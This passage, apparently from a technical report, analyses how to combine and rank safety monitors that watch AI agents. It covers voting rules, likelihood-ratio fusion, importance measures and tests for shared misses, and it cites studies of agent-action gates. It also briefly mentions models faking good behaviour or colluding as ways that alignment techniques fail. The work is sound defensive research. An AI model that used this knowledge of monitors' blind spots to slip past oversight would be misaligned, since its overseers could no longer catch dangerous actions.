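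2. Stopping is cheaper when the pattern's likelihood ratio, its probability on dangerous events divided by its probability on harmless ones, is greater than r.
3. If the monitors are independent on both kinds of event, the ratio is a product with one factor for each monitor. The factor is p_i/f_i for a flag and q_i/(1 − f_i) for a pass. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum.

The rule therefore adds ln(p_i/f_i) for each flag and ln(q_i/(1 − f_i)) for each pass, and stops the event if the total is above ln r. For correlated verdicts, *Optimal Data Fusion of Correlated Local Decisions in Multiple Sensor Detection Systems* gives a version of the rule with extra terms for the correlations.

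| Monitor | Added for a flag | Added for a pass | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.25 | −1.19 | 5.44 |
| 2 | 3.69 | −1.59 | 5.28 |
| 3 | 2.89 | −2.25 | 5.14 |

A flag from monitor 1 is the strongest evidence of danger because that monitor rarely raises false alarms, and a pass from monitor 3 is the strongest evidence of safety because that monitor rarely misses. If monitors 2 and 3 flag an event and monitor 1 passes it, the total is 3.69 + 2.89 − 1.19 = 5.39. With r = 10 the limit is ln 10 = 2.30, so the rule stops the event. If only monitor 1 flags the event, the total is 0.41 and the rule lets the event through.

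These are the likelihood ratios for all eight patterns:

| Monitors that flag | Probability on dangerous events | Probability on harmless events | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2 and 3 | 0.504 | 0.00001 | 50,400 |
| 1 and 2 | 0.056 | 0.00019 | 295 |
| 1 and 3 | 0.126 | 0.00049 | 257 |
| 2 and 3 | 0.216 | 0.00099 | 218 |
| 1 only | 0.014 | 0.00931 | 1.50 |
| 2 only | 0.024 | 0.01881 | 1.28 |
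| 3 only | 0.054 | 0.04851 | 1.11 |
| None | 0.006 | 0.92169 | 0.0065 |

Every pattern with two flags has a higher ratio than any pattern with one. For any r between 1.5 and 218, the best rule is to require two flags, so the plain count performs just as well. Outside that range, it can perform slightly worse. At r = 1.4, for instance, the best rule also stops events that only monitor 1 flags.

The count does so well here because the three differences in the table of weights are nearly equal. In *Decision Fusion in Wireless Networks*, Abdelkader, Al-Dweik and colleagues (2026) note that counting is a special case of the Chair–Varshney rule when all detectors have the same detection and false alarm rates.

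The loss can be large when the monitors are very unequal. *StepShield* (2026) evaluates monitors that look for rogue behaviour by AI agents. One, LLMJudge, detected 95.4% of rogue cases with a false alarm rate of 5.6%. Another, StaticGuard, detected 86% but raised false alarms on 78% of harmless cases. A flag from LLMJudge adds 2.84 to the total, compared with 0.10 for a flag from StaticGuard.

A 2-of-3 vote among LLMJudge, StaticGuard and a third monitor with StaticGuard's error rates would detect 96.9% of rogue cases and stop 63% of harmless ones if the three were independent. In the *StepShield* test set, 8.1% of cases are rogue. At that rate, the Chair–Varshney rule follows LLMJudge alone whenever a miss is counted as between about 1.7 and 190 times as bad as a false alarm. The two weak monitors are then irrelevant components, with zero importance on either measure.

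The weights are only as accurate as the estimates of p_i and f_i used to compute them. *Decision Fusion with Unknown Sensor Detection Probability* (2013) considers sensors with known false alarm rates but unknown detection rates. A plain count always beat one of the more complex rules, even though that rule used more information about the sensors. A team with few test cases may reasonably keep the plain count.

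### What thresholding before the vote loses

No rule for combining verdicts can recover the information lost to thresholds, because a score just above the threshold and a score near the maximum each become one flag. Suppose three independent, equally good monitors give scores that are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, centered on 0 for harmless events and 2 for dangerous ones. The system is allowed to flag 1% of harmless events.

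| Method | False alarm rate allowed for each monitor | Detection |
|---|---|---|
| One monitor alone | 1% | 37% |
| Vote with k = 1 | 0.3% | 56% |
| Vote with k = 3 | 21.5% | 70% |
| Vote with k = 2 | 5.9% | 74% |
| Sum of the three scores | No separate thresholds | 87% |

Adding the monitors' scores before applying a threshold gives half as many misses as the best voting rule. One very high score can make up for two that fall just short, which a vote does not allow.

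Real monitors do not always gain this much. Karne compared two ways of combining each of the 21 pairs of monitors, with a shared false alarm limit of 1%. One method flagged a request when at least one monitor did, and the other averaged the ranks of the two monitors' scores. Averaging let fewer of the 344 requests through for 13 pairs and more for 8. The best pair, WildGuard with gpt-oss-safeguard, let through 133 with averaging and 163 with the first method, compared with 153 for the best single monitor. Averaging made all six pairs with Llama Guard 3 worse, because Llama Guard 3 was the weakest monitor but counted as much as its partner.

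Cunningham and colleagues describe Anthropic's production system, which weights its monitors' scores. A probe reads every exchange and passes about 5.5% of traffic to a separate classifier. For those exchanges, the system adds 0.55 times the probe's score to 0.45 times the classifier's and applies one threshold to the sum. Both scores are logits (logarithms of odds), so adding them closely resembles the Chair–Varshney sum. In a trial on real traffic, the system flagged 0.05% of queries.

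Sensor engineers often send one-bit verdicts to save power and bandwidth, but monitors that run on the same servers can pass on full scores with almost no overhead. For these monitors, robustness is a better reason to threshold each score before combining the results. Viswanathan and Varshney give the example of radio receivers, where engineers threshold each antenna's signal and take a k-of-n vote if they cannot fully describe the signals' statistics. Similarly, a monitor score that drifts after a model update could badly distort a sum, but it can change only one verdict in a vote.

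### Importance measures for graded scores

Reliability theory also covers components with more than two states, such as a pump that can run at half capacity. Language model scores can fit this multi-state approach well. Bista, Jadhav and colleagues (2026) found in *ConformalGuard* that scores from language models without task-specific training took only 10 or 11 different values. A team can divide finer scores into bands.

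*Birnbaum criticality and importance measures for multistate systems with repairable components*, by Huseby, Kalinowska and Abrahamsen, traces one of the first importance measures for multistate systems to W. Griffith in 1980. Griffith's measure gives each component a list of values, one for each step up from one state to the next. For a graded monitor and a yes-or-no outcome, each value is the probability that raising the monitor's score by that step changes the outcome.

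Suppose monitor 3 can return "pass", "suspicious" or "dangerous", worth 0, 1 and 2 points. Monitors 1 and 2 still give one point for a flag. The system stops an event at two points, so a "dangerous" verdict from monitor 3 is enough by itself.

| Step in monitor 3's score | Reached on dangerous events | Importance there | Reached on harmless events | Importance there |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pass to suspicious | 0.90 | 0.38 | 0.05 | 0.030 |
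| Suspicious to dangerous | 0.50 | 0.06 | 0.002 | 0.970 |

System reliability is the reliability with monitor 3 silent, plus each step's importance times the probability of reaching it: 0.56 + 0.90 × 0.38 + 0.50 × 0.06 = 0.932. The same calculation for harmless events gives g = 0.0036. With r = 10, the extra level is worth having because it reduces the cost from 0.115 to 0.104. It would no longer be worth having if monitor 3 returned "dangerous" for 1% of harmless events, because the upper step decides the outcome on 97% of them.

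Griffith's list is the best substitute for Birnbaum importance when a team plans to improve a graded monitor. If retraining changes the monitor's probability of reaching each level, the exact change in h is the sum of those changes, each multiplied by the matching step importance, as long as the other monitors stay the same.

Ranking monitors, however, requires a single number for each one. Ramirez-Marquez and Coit (2005), in *Composite importance measures for multi-state systems with multi-state components*, proposed composite measures, which combine the values for all of a component's states into one. Huseby and colleagues define four measures of their own. Two are forward-looking and concern the effect of a component's next change of state, and two are backward-looking and concern the effect of its most recent change. In each pair, one measures the probability that the system's state changes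 and the other measures the expected size of the change.

These measures are defined for components that wear out and are repaired. A monitor instead produces a new score for each event. If the "next state" is the monitor's score on another randomly chosen dangerous event, the forward-looking and backward-looking measures are equal. If the outcome is also yes-or-no, the probability of a change equals its expected size. All four measures then give the probability that replacing the monitor's score with its score on that other event would change the outcome.

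For a monitor that only flags or passes, this probability is 2·p_i·q_i·I^B(i), which is twice its covariance importance. Half the swap probability is therefore a natural way to extend covariance importance to graded scores, and it gives a single ranking. In the example, it is 0.034 for monitor 1, 0.030 for monitor 2 and 0.049 for monitor 3. Monitor 3 ranked last when it could only flag or pass, but the extra level moves it to first.

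The expected size of a change matters if the system's response is also graded, for example if it can allow an action, send it to a reviewer or block it. Huseby and colleagues show that ranking by expected size can change the order of components in a simulated flow network with seven components. Two components were the most likely to change the total flow, with a probability of 0.64 each. Another pair had a probability of 0.53 but larger capacities, and ranked first by expected change in flow, at 1.34 against 1.24.

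## Testing whether monitors fail on the same cases

The formulas for system reliability and both importance measures assume that monitors miss dangerous events independently. A team can check this before it trusts a ranking:

1. Run every monitor on the same labelled dangerous events, with the thresholds it will have in use.
2. Record which monitors missed each event and count each pattern of misses.
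3. Multiply the miss rates together, and compare the result with the share of events that all the monitors missed.
4. Calculate the correlation between the misses of each pair of monitors.
5. Check whether some events are harder for every monitor, and how much of the correlation this explains.

### Recording the verdicts

The labels should come from people or known outcomes, not from another language model. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) found that a language model acting as a judge overrates models less accurate than itself, because it marks their wrong answers correct when it would have given the same ones. A model that labels the test events could likewise hide the misses it shares with the monitors.

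Yang (2026), in *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, tested five gates that check an AI agent's actions before they run. One gate used 174 fixed text patterns, and the other four were language-model judges. Yang hid the written descriptions of the actions from the judges because 126 of the 560 descriptions of dangerous actions contained a word that gave the answer away. In 50 of 112 batches, one judge was a different model version from the one Yang had requested, so a team should log the model version with every verdict.

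The team must also decide how to count a verdict such as "review", which passes the action to a person. GPT-5.5 missed 1.4% of the dangerous actions if "review" counted as a catch and 9.8% if it did not.

Without labels, a team can only find a lower limit on shared errors. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, paired statements so that exactly one of each pair was true. If two models each accept both statements, they share an error. After a correction for the models' tendency to answer "yes", this check caught between 30% and 78% of the shared errors in their written answers, depending on the dataset. It misses cases where both models accept the false statement and reject the true one.

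### Comparing joint misses with the product

Suppose the three monitors in the running example produce this log for 1,000 dangerous events:

| Monitors that miss | Expected if independent | Count in the log |
|---|---|---|
| None | 504 | 570 |
| 1 only | 216 | 180 |
| 2 only | 126 | 90 |
| 3 only | 56 | 30 |
| 1 and 2 | 54 | 60 |
| 1 and 3 | 24 | 20 |
| 2 and 3 | 14 | 10 |
| 1, 2 and 3 | 6 | 40 |

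The monitors still miss 30%, 20% and 10% of events, so testing them one at a time would not reveal a problem. All three miss the same 40 events, whereas multiplying their miss rates gives an expected 6.

The count that matters most depends on k, the number of flags the vote requires. If one flag is enough, the vote misses only the events that all three monitors miss, and there are almost seven times as many of these as expected if the monitors failed independently. The 2-of-3 vote misses every event that at least two monitors miss, and there are 130 of these instead of the expected 98, about a third more.

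A simple test shows whether such a gap could be chance. Let N be the number of events, P the probability of a joint failure if the monitors are independent, and K the number of joint failures in the log. Then

z = (K − N·P) / √(N·P·(1 − P)).

For the 2-of-3 vote, z = (130 − 98)/9.4 = 3.4. If the monitors failed independently, z would exceed 2.33 only about 1% of the time. The formula uses a normal approximation, which is poor for small expected counts, such as the 6 here. An exact binomial test is better in those cases.

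### Independently written programs

This test comes from a 1986 experiment on software. Engineers had hoped to make critical programs more reliable by having separate people write several versions from one specification and taking a vote among their outputs. The flap controls of the Airbus A310 and railway signals around Gothenburg already used pairs of programs.

In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, Knight and Leveson asked students at two American universities to write the same program without discussing it with each other. The program had to decide from simulated radar data whether to launch an interceptor against a missile. The students produced 27 versions, and each passed 200 acceptance tests. Knight and Leveson then ran all of them on a million random cases and compared the results with those of a heavily tested reference program.

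The versions were very reliable individually. Six never failed, and the worst failed on just under 1% of cases. But at least two versions failed together on 1,255 cases, compared with roughly 127 expected if they had failed independently at their individual rates (z = 100.5). Eight versions failed together on two of the cases.

About half of the faults affected more than one version. Four programmers assumed that comparing the cosines of two angles was the same as comparing the angles, which is not true at limited numerical precision. Others overlooked one of the ways three points can lie on a straight line. That mistake made one version fail 231 times and another 37 times, and the first version failed on all 37 of those cases. Versions from one university also shared faults with versions from the other, so having the same teachers does not fully explain them.

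The experiment covered one small program, and most of the programmers had less than a year of work experience. Knight and Leveson concluded only that voting among versions could be less reliable than it would be if the versions failed independently, not that it was useless. Some supporters of the method disputed the work. In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson accuse them of making inaccurate statements about it.

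### Correlation between pairs

The correlation between the misses of monitors i and j is

ρ = [P(both miss) − q_i·q_j] / √(p_i·q_i·p_j·q_j).

It is zero if the two miss independently. Gorbett and colleagues rearrange the formula to show what produces joint misses:

P(both miss) = q_i·q_j + ρ·√(p_i·q_i·p_j·q_j).

The first term depends only on how often each monitor misses, and the second is the extra overlap from correlation. These are the values for the log:

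| Pair | Both miss, expected | Both miss, in the log | ρ | Highest possible ρ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | 60 | 100 | 0.22 | 0.76 |
| 1 and 3 | 30 | 60 | 0.22 | 0.51 |
| 2 and 3 | 20 | 50 | 0.25 | 0.67 |

The last column is below 1 because two monitors cannot both miss more events than the better one misses. Monitors 1 and 3 have the same correlation as monitors 1 and 2, but their overlap is closer to the maximum their miss rates allow. Yang therefore reports each correlation both as it is and as a fraction of its maximum.

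*When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) proves that pairwise correlations are not enough to determine how often three or more monitors all miss. In the running example, even if every pair of the three monitors were exactly uncorrelated, all three could miss together on anywhere from 0 to 20 events in 1,000. As that number rose from 0 to 20, the reliability of the 2-of-3 vote would rise from 0.890 to 0.930, because fewer events would be missed by exactly two monitors. Counting the events that all three miss avoids the problem.

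Chen also measured the gap for 67 language models from 21 providers. All 67 failed on the same 17 of 330 mathematics problems (5.2%), while a statistical model fitted to the correlation of every pair predicted 2.3%. A simpler statistical model based on the average correlation matched the data for pairs but increasingly underestimated shared failures as Chen added language models, so the error is likely to be smaller for three monitors than for 67.

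The test format also affects how many shared failures appear. In a set of multiple-choice science questions, Chen found none that every model got wrong. When the models had to answer 79 of these questions in their own words, every model failed the same 10. In a large group, some model can often pick the right option by luck. A monitor that can only flag or pass an event is even more likely to be right by luck. Adding a monitor that flags half of all events at random halves the number of harmful events that every monitor misses, but it also flags half of all harmless events. A low joint-miss count is therefore a good sign only if false alarms are also low.

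### Whether difficulty explains the correlation

Two monitors' misses can be correlated just because some events are hard. Suppose 200 of the 1,000 events in the log are hard. Monitor 1 misses 60% of these and monitor 2 misses 50%. Of the 800 easy events, monitor 1 misses 22.5% and monitor 2 misses 12.5%. If they miss independently within each group, we expect both to miss 60 hard events and 22.5 easy ones, or 82.5 in total.

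The log has 100 joint misses, 40 more than the simple product predicts. Difficulty accounts for 22.5 of those 40, or 56%. The other 17.5 might come from a weakness the monitors share or from differences in difficulty within the two groups.

Correlation caused by difficulty still violates independence, and the vote still lets the extra events through. If difficulty explains all of the correlation, the correlation will change with the share of hard events in the traffic, and the independence formulas still work within each level of difficulty. If it doesn't, the team has reason to look for something the monitors have in common, such as training data.

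The measure of difficulty should not depend on the two monitors being compared. Yang scored each action by how many of the other gates missed it. Difficulty explained between 32% and 62% of the judges' excess joint misses, depending on which gates were used for scoring and how "review" was counted. That range is too wide to tell whether the judges shared a weakness. With only three monitors, each pair leaves one other monitor for scoring difficulty, so human ratings are a better choice.

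The labels of events that every monitor misses also need rechecking. *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) identifies seven questions on which at least 36 of 37 models gave the same wrong answer. In six of them, the answer key was wrong or more than one option was correct. Similarly, a harmless event mislabeled "dangerous" can look like a shared miss.

### Nine judges and two effective votes

In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) tested nine language models from seven families, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, on three natural language inference datasets. In two of the datasets, the models decided whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. In the third, they chose the better of two explanations. Kohli used 1,000 items from each dataset. Each item had labels from 100 people, and the most common label counted as correct.

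On the main dataset, MNLI, the nine judges' error rates ranged from 28% to 36%. If their errors were independent, they would be expected to all be wrong together on 0.04 items in 1,000, but this happened on 51. They were all right on 290, about ten times as many as independence predicts.

The mean correlation between the judges' errors was 0.391. Kohli converted this into an effective number of votes using a formula from survey statistics. For n voters with mean correlation ρ, it is

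n_eff = n / (1 + (n − 1)·ρ).

This is the number of independent votes whose average would vary as much as the average of the n correlated ones. For the nine judges, it is 9/(1 + 8 × 0.391) = 2.18. The first five judges give 1.96 on average, and adding more judges at this correlation could never raise the number above 1/0.391, or about 2.6.

Kohli also simulated judges that made the same kinds of errors as the real ones at each of three difficulty levels, but voted independently. The table compares the simulated panel with the real one and also includes RewardBench, a test in which the judges choose the better of two responses.

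| Dataset | Mean correlation | Effective votes | Panel accuracy | Best single judge | Predicted if independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI | 0.391 | 2.18 | 72.0% | 71.8% | 94.0% |
| SNLI | 0.354 | 2.35 | 77.7% | 84.2% | 91.7% |
| AlphaNLI | 0.328 | 2.48 | 88.7% | 91.2% | 96.3% |
| RewardBench | 0.440 | 1.99 | 92.7% | 95.5% | 99.5% |

The best single judge did better than the panel on three of the four datasets and about as well on the fourth. Weighting the judges by accuracy recovered almost none of the shortfall. Rewording the prompt made little difference on MNLI, and asking the judges to reason step by step lowered the effective number of votes to 1.94.

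Difficulty explained little of the correlation. Kohli shuffled each judge's errors among items on which the human annotators had disagreed to a similar extent, which kept the effect of difficulty but removed any other link between the judges. The mean correlation fell from 0.391 to 0.060. However, in 22 of the 51 items that every judge got wrong, no label had the support of half the annotators, so the "wrong" answer may have been reasonable.

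The effective number of votes describes how much an average varies, not the chance that every judge is wrong. If 2.18 independent judges had the panel's mean error rate of 32.5%, they would all be wrong on about 86 items in 1,000, but the actual figure was 51. To get a count for joint misses, Yang divides the logarithm of the joint miss rate by the logarithm of the geometric mean of the separate miss rates. This gives 2.6 for Kohli's panel.

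Kohli's models were judging language tasks, not watching for dangerous behaviour, and a monitor that missed a third of dangerous events would be a poor one. The figure of two effective votes may therefore not apply to safety monitors. The method still applies to them, and it needs only the log of verdicts.

Kim and colleagues found shared errors on a larger scale, comparing 349 models on 12,032 multiple-choice questions, 71 models on 14,042 questions, and 20 models that rated how well résumés matched job descriptions. When two of the 71 models were both wrong, they chose the same answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% for random choices. For the 349 models, the figures were 42% and 13%. This measure would be useless for monitors, because two monitors that both miss an event always give the same answer, "safe".

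In both groups, models from the same company agreed more on wrong answers, and so did more accurate models, even from different companies. Replacing every monitor with a stronger model may therefore reduce each one's misses while making the remaining misses more likely to fall on the same cases.

### Are different kinds of monitor less correlated?

Using models from different developers seems to help only slightly. In Kohli's panel, pairs from the same family had a mean correlation only 0.047 higher than other pairs, and the three most correlated pairs all came from different families. Gorbett and colleagues tested 15 models as judges of true and false statements, using probes to read the models' verdicts from their activations. With one type of probe, pairing models from different families cut the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false statements that both models accepted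 fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another type, the correlation also fell, but the share rose from 8.4% to 8.9%. The models' own error rates mattered more than whether they came from the same family.

The case for mixing methods is stronger. Yang's data include joint misses for 560 actions that the gates should have blocked:

| Pair | Separate miss rates | Both miss, expected | Both miss, actual |
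|---|---|---|---|
| Two language-model judges | 10.5% and 10.5% | 1.1% | 5.2% |
| Text patterns and one of these judges | 13.4% and 10.5% | 1.4% | 1.3% |

When "review" counted as a catch, the median correlation was 0.34 between judges and close to zero between the text patterns and a judge. The DeepSeek judge, which came from another company, was about as correlated with the other judges as they were with each other.

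Yang does not claim that the text patterns and the judges fail independently. There was too little data to pass an independence test with limits set in advance. The developers had also used two of the three collections of actions to improve the patterns. On the third, the patterns missed 52.9% of dangerous actions, so they added much less protection. On a collection from another team, where every gate missed most cases, the failures of the patterns and judges were about halfway between independent and completely overlapping. None of the tests involved anyone trying to get around the gates.

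Yang describes an earlier study of seven defences around a single model, including text filters, a safety classifier and probes. Although the defences used different methods, their misses were positively correlated in every pair the researchers could measure, with correlations from 0.30 to 0.75. Most of the association disappeared once the researchers accounted for difficulty.

For classifiers built for production, Cunningham and colleagues report correlations between scores, not counts of joint misses. In test conversations where people tried to defeat the safeguards, the scores of a probe and a separate classifier were less correlated than those of two separate classifiers. The probe and classifier together also let fewer attacks succeed than the two classifiers did. Gorbett and colleagues found no such advantage from using probes on both models. The correlation between the two probes'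 errors was 0.28, about the same as the 0.25 between errors in the two models' written answers. The two findings are compatible because Cunningham and colleagues paired a probe with a separate classifier, not with another probe.

The evidence monitors read may matter as much as how they work. In *Correlated Failures of AI Approval Monitors*, Zanolini (2026) found that monitors reading the same evidence tended to fail together, so a rule that counted evidence sources worked better than one that counted votes.

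For a team choosing its next monitor, one that uses a different method or source of evidence is therefore likely to help more than another company's language model, provided it is good enough on its own. Low correlation helps little if the monitor misses half of all dangerous events. Better accuracy can also add nothing. Extra patterns for cloud software cut the miss rate of Yang's text-pattern layer from 13.9% to 11.1%, with "review" counted as a miss, but they caught no action that any group of three judges had let through.

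### Failure modes that alignment techniques share

A log can only show joint misses on the kinds of events it contains. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (Dung and Mai, 2025) takes a theoretical approach to safety techniques that may face untested conditions. It gives the example of ten techniques that each fail with probability 0.1. The probability that all ten fail together is one in ten billion if their failures are independent, but one in ten if they are perfectly correlated.

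Dung and Mai compare seven ways of making AI systems safe:

- Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a model on people's ratings of its answers.
- Reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF) uses another model's ratings.
- Weak-to-strong training has a weaker supervisor teach a stronger model.
- Debate has two models argue before a human judge.
- Representation engineering changes a model's internal activations.
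- Iterated amplification builds up a model's abilities from subtasks that a person has set.
- Scientist AI is a proposed system that explains and predicts but does not pursue goals.

They then judge which of seven conditions could make each technique fail.

| Condition | Techniques it could defeat | Unclear |
|---|---|---|
| Developers are unwilling to pay the cost of safety | Iterated amplification, Scientist AI | Debate |
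| AI abilities become extreme or jump suddenly | RLHF, RLAIF, weak-to-strong, debate | Scientist AI |
| Models learn early in training to fake good behaviour | RLHF, RLAIF, weak-to-strong, representation engineering | None |
| AI systems collude | RLAIF, weak-to-strong, debate | Scientist AI |
| Narrow training makes a model misbehave broadly | RLHF, RLAIF, weak-to-strong, debate | None |
| Checking work is not much easier than doing it | RLHF, RLAIF, weak-to-strong, debate | None |
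| Good behaviour in training does not carry over safely | All except Scientist AI | None |

RLHF, RLAIF and weak-to-strong training are easy to add to current models, but they share almost all of their failure modes, so using all three adds less protection than it seems to. Debate and representation engineering complement each other better, since the only weakness they clearly share is the last one in the table.

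The entries are judgments, not measurements, and some are debatable. For example, the table lists iterated amplification as having no problems with deception or collusion, but according to the paper's text it may be prone to both. Two techniques that share a failure mode may differ greatly in how likely they are to fail when it occurs, so counting shared modes does not give a correlation.

These are mostly ways of training a model, but a team could draw up a similar table for its monitors. The conditions might include a language missing from the training data, an input too long to read in full, or an outage in a service that several monitors use. The test set should then include every condition that could make all the monitors fail, because the team cannot find shared misses in a log that contains no such events.

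## Recalculating importance when failures are shared

In the log of 1,000 dangerous events, the three monitors had the same miss rates as in the running example, but all three missed the same 40 events. Shared misses change the importance measures as well as system reliability.

One identity still holds for any monitor that only flags or passes. Let D_i be the vote's success rate on events that monitor i flags minus its success rate on events that monitor i misses. Then

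covariance importance = p_i·q_i·D_i.

The proof does not assume independence. By definition, the covariance is p_i times the difference between the success rate on flagged events and h. Since h is the average of the success rates on flagged and unflagged events, weighted by p_i and q_i, that difference is q_i·D_i, so the covariance is p_i·q_i·D_i.

If the monitors miss independently, D_i is the probability that monitor i is pivotal. If they tend to miss the same events, D_i also depends on what monitor i's verdict indicates about the event. When monitor 1 misses an event, the others are more likely to have missed it too, so the vote often fails even when monitor 1's verdict doesn't change the outcome.

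### Definitions of Birnbaum importance that no longer agree

The log gives these values for the 2-of-3 vote:

| Monitor | Birnbaum importance if independent | Probability of being pivotal | D_i | Covariance importance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.26 | 0.200 | 0.386 | 0.081 |
| 2 | 0.34 | 0.280 | 0.525 | 0.084 |
| 3 | 0.38 | 0.300 | 0.633 | 0.057 |

Shared misses make the monitors agree more often, which lowers the probability that a monitor is pivotal and raises D_i. Monitor 2 now has the highest covariance importance, whereas monitor 1 had the highest under independence.

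The gap between the two middle columns can reach its maximum. Suppose all three monitors flag the same 90% of dangerous events and miss the same 10%. Each monitor's verdict always matches the vote's outcome, so D_i is 1, but no monitor is ever pivotal because the other two always agree.

For independent components, Birnbaum importance is also the rate at which h rises with p_i. Miziuła and Navarro extend this definition to dependent components in *Birnbaum importance measure for reliability systems with dependent components*. They describe the dependence with a copula, a function that links the components' separate probabilities to their joint probabilities, and hold the copula fixed while p_i changes.

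The paper's simplest example is a series system of two components that tend to fail together. Each works with probability 0.8, so all the definitions of importance would give 0.80 if the components were independent. With the example's copula, the rate of increase is 0.69, the probability of being pivotal is 0.80 and D_i is 0.83. The paper treats the last two as a single measure, which is correct only under independence. It also proves that the rate of increase equals the probability of being pivotal at every reliability level only if the component is independent of all the others.

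When a monitor returns scores, loosening its threshold slightly adds flags, among dangerous events, only on those whose scores fall just short of the threshold. Miziuła and Navarro's results imply that the rate of increase is the fraction of these borderline events that exactly k − 1 of the other monitors flag. A team can estimate this fraction by counting events close to the threshold.

Retraining may fix different misses. If it fixed a random sample of one monitor's misses in the log, each percentage point added to that monitor's detection rate would raise h by 0.27 points for monitor 1, 0.35 for monitor 2 and 0.30 for monitor 3. Monitor 2 would then be the best to retrain if adding a point took the same effort for each monitor, although monitor 3 is pivotal most often.

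Dependence can also reverse a ranking based on the rate of increase. Miziuła and Navarro give the example of a bridge system, which has two routes of two components each and a link between the routes. If all five components are independent and work with probability 0.8, each route component has an importance of 0.211 and the link has 0.051. As each route component becomes perfectly correlated with the one diagonally opposite, its importance falls toward 0.16 and the link's rises toward 0.32. Each diagonal pair then acts as one component, so the system becomes a 2-of-3 vote among the two pairs and the link.

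*Dynamic Importance Measure for K-out-of-n System in Presence of Dependent Failure* (Lyu and Si, 2018) also warns that dependence can make the usual ranking wrong in k-of-n systems.

### An index based on explained variance

Arriaza and colleagues propose an index for dependent components that measures how well one component predicts the system. It is the share of the variance in the system's lifetime that the component's lifetime explains. Monitors have verdicts instead of lifetimes, and the same definition then gives the squared correlation between the monitor's verdict and the outcome:

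R_i² = p_i·q_i·D_i² / [h·(1 − h)].

In the log, R_i² is 0.28 for monitor 1, 0.39 for monitor 2 and 0.32 for monitor 3. Independent monitors with the same detection rates would have values of 0.16, 0.21 and 0.15. Shared misses make every monitor a better predictor of the outcome and move monitor 3 from last place to second.

Computing the original index requires a full model of the component lifetimes and their copula. Arriaza and colleagues use such a model to simulate a ship's control system, in which manual valves account for about 89% of the variance, an electric motor 3%, and each of two control panels about 0.5%. Increasing the dependence to the maximum their copula allows barely changes these figures. This is weak evidence that the index is robust to dependence, because any three of the four components are still independent under that copula.

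### A model with shared-miss cases

Suppose a fraction e of dangerous events are shared-miss cases, which every monitor misses, and that the monitors' misses are independent on all other dangerous events. Let p_i, h, I^B(i) and I^c(i) now be the values outside the shared-miss cases. Over all dangerous events, monitor i flags a fraction (1 − e)·p_i and the vote stops a fraction (1 − e)·h.

Covariance importance over all dangerous events follows in three steps:

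1. Outside the shared-miss cases, monitor i and the vote both succeed with probability I^c(i) + p_i·h. Over all dangerous events, this probability is (1 − e)·[I^c(i) + p_i·h].
2. Subtract the product of the overall success rates, (1 − e)²·p_i·h.
3. Since (1 − e) − (1 − e)² = e(1 − e), the result is

covariance importance = (1 − e)·I^c(i) + e(1 − e)·p_i·h.

The added amount, e(1 − e)·p_i·h, is larger for more reliable monitors because they miss few cases other than the shared misses, all of which the vote also misses. This favours the monitors that rank low on covariance importance when failures are independent.

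| Share of shared-miss cases, e | Monitor 1 | Monitor 2 | Monitor 3 | Covariance order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.0546 | 0.0544 | 0.0342 | 1, 2, 3 |
| 0.05 | 0.0819 | 0.0860 | 0.0711 | 2, 1, 3 |
| 0.15 | 0.127 | 0.138 | 0.133 | 2, 3, 1 |
| 0.30 | 0.171 | 0.190 | 0.194 | 3, 2, 1 |

Monitor 2 overtakes monitor 1 when 0.2% of dangerous events are shared-miss cases. Monitor 3 overtakes monitor 1 at 11.3% and monitor 2 at 22.4%, which fully reverses the original ranking.

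These limits come from the earlier comparison of two monitors, where a and b are the probabilities that exactly k − 2 and exactly k − 1 of the remaining monitors flag. If monitor i is more reliable than monitor j, covariance importance ranks it first when

e > (a·p_i·p_j − b·q_i·q_j) / h.

For monitors 3 and 2, this limit is (0.216 − 0.014)/0.902 = 0.224. If fewer than n flags are enough, the limit is below 1, so a large enough share of shared-miss cases ranks the monitors by reliability. If every monitor must flag, the limit is 1 and the less reliable monitor always ranks higher.

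### Which rankings survive

No monitor in the 2-of-3 vote is pivotal in a shared-miss case, because none of the others flag and one flag is not enough. The probability of being pivotal is therefore (1 − e)·I^B(i). With e = 0.05, it is 0.247, 0.323 and 0.361 for monitors 1, 2 and 3. Silencing a monitor makes no difference in shared-miss cases, so risk achievement is also multiplied by 1 − e, which gives 0.173, 0.258 and 0.325. The factor is the same for every monitor, so neither ranking changes.

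If one flag is enough to stop the event, every monitor counts as pivotal in a shared-miss case. This adds e to each monitor's probability of being pivotal, so the ranking still doesn't change. The loss from silencing a monitor is still multiplied by 1 − e.

The voting rule also determines how many monitors a team must improve. If monitor 3 learned to flag every shared-miss case, the 2-of-3 vote would still miss all of them, because it needs two flags and monitors 1 and 2 would still raise none. With k = 1, the same improvement would raise system reliability by e.

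Covariance importance can also be misleading for a monitor with no vote. Suppose a fourth monitor runs in shadow mode and also misses the shared-miss cases. Its I^c is zero, so its covariance importance is e(1 − e)·p_i·h. With e = 0.05 and a detection reliability of 0.8 outside the shared-miss cases, this is 0.0343, slightly more than monitor 3's value under independence.

With e = 0.3, a shadow monitor that caught everything except the shared-miss cases would have a covariance importance of 0.189, compared with 0.171 for monitor 1. Removing the shadow monitor would change nothing, but removing monitor 1 while still requiring two flags would let through 127 more of every 1,000 dangerous events.

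### Why checking system reliability is not enough

A team that tests on all dangerous events measures the overall detection rates. With e = 0.05, these are 0.665, 0.76 and 0.855. Putting them into the independence formulas gives the following errors:

| k | Actual system reliability | Calculated as if independent |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.944 | 0.988 |
| 2 | 0.857 | 0.860 |
| 3 | 0.479 | 0.432 |

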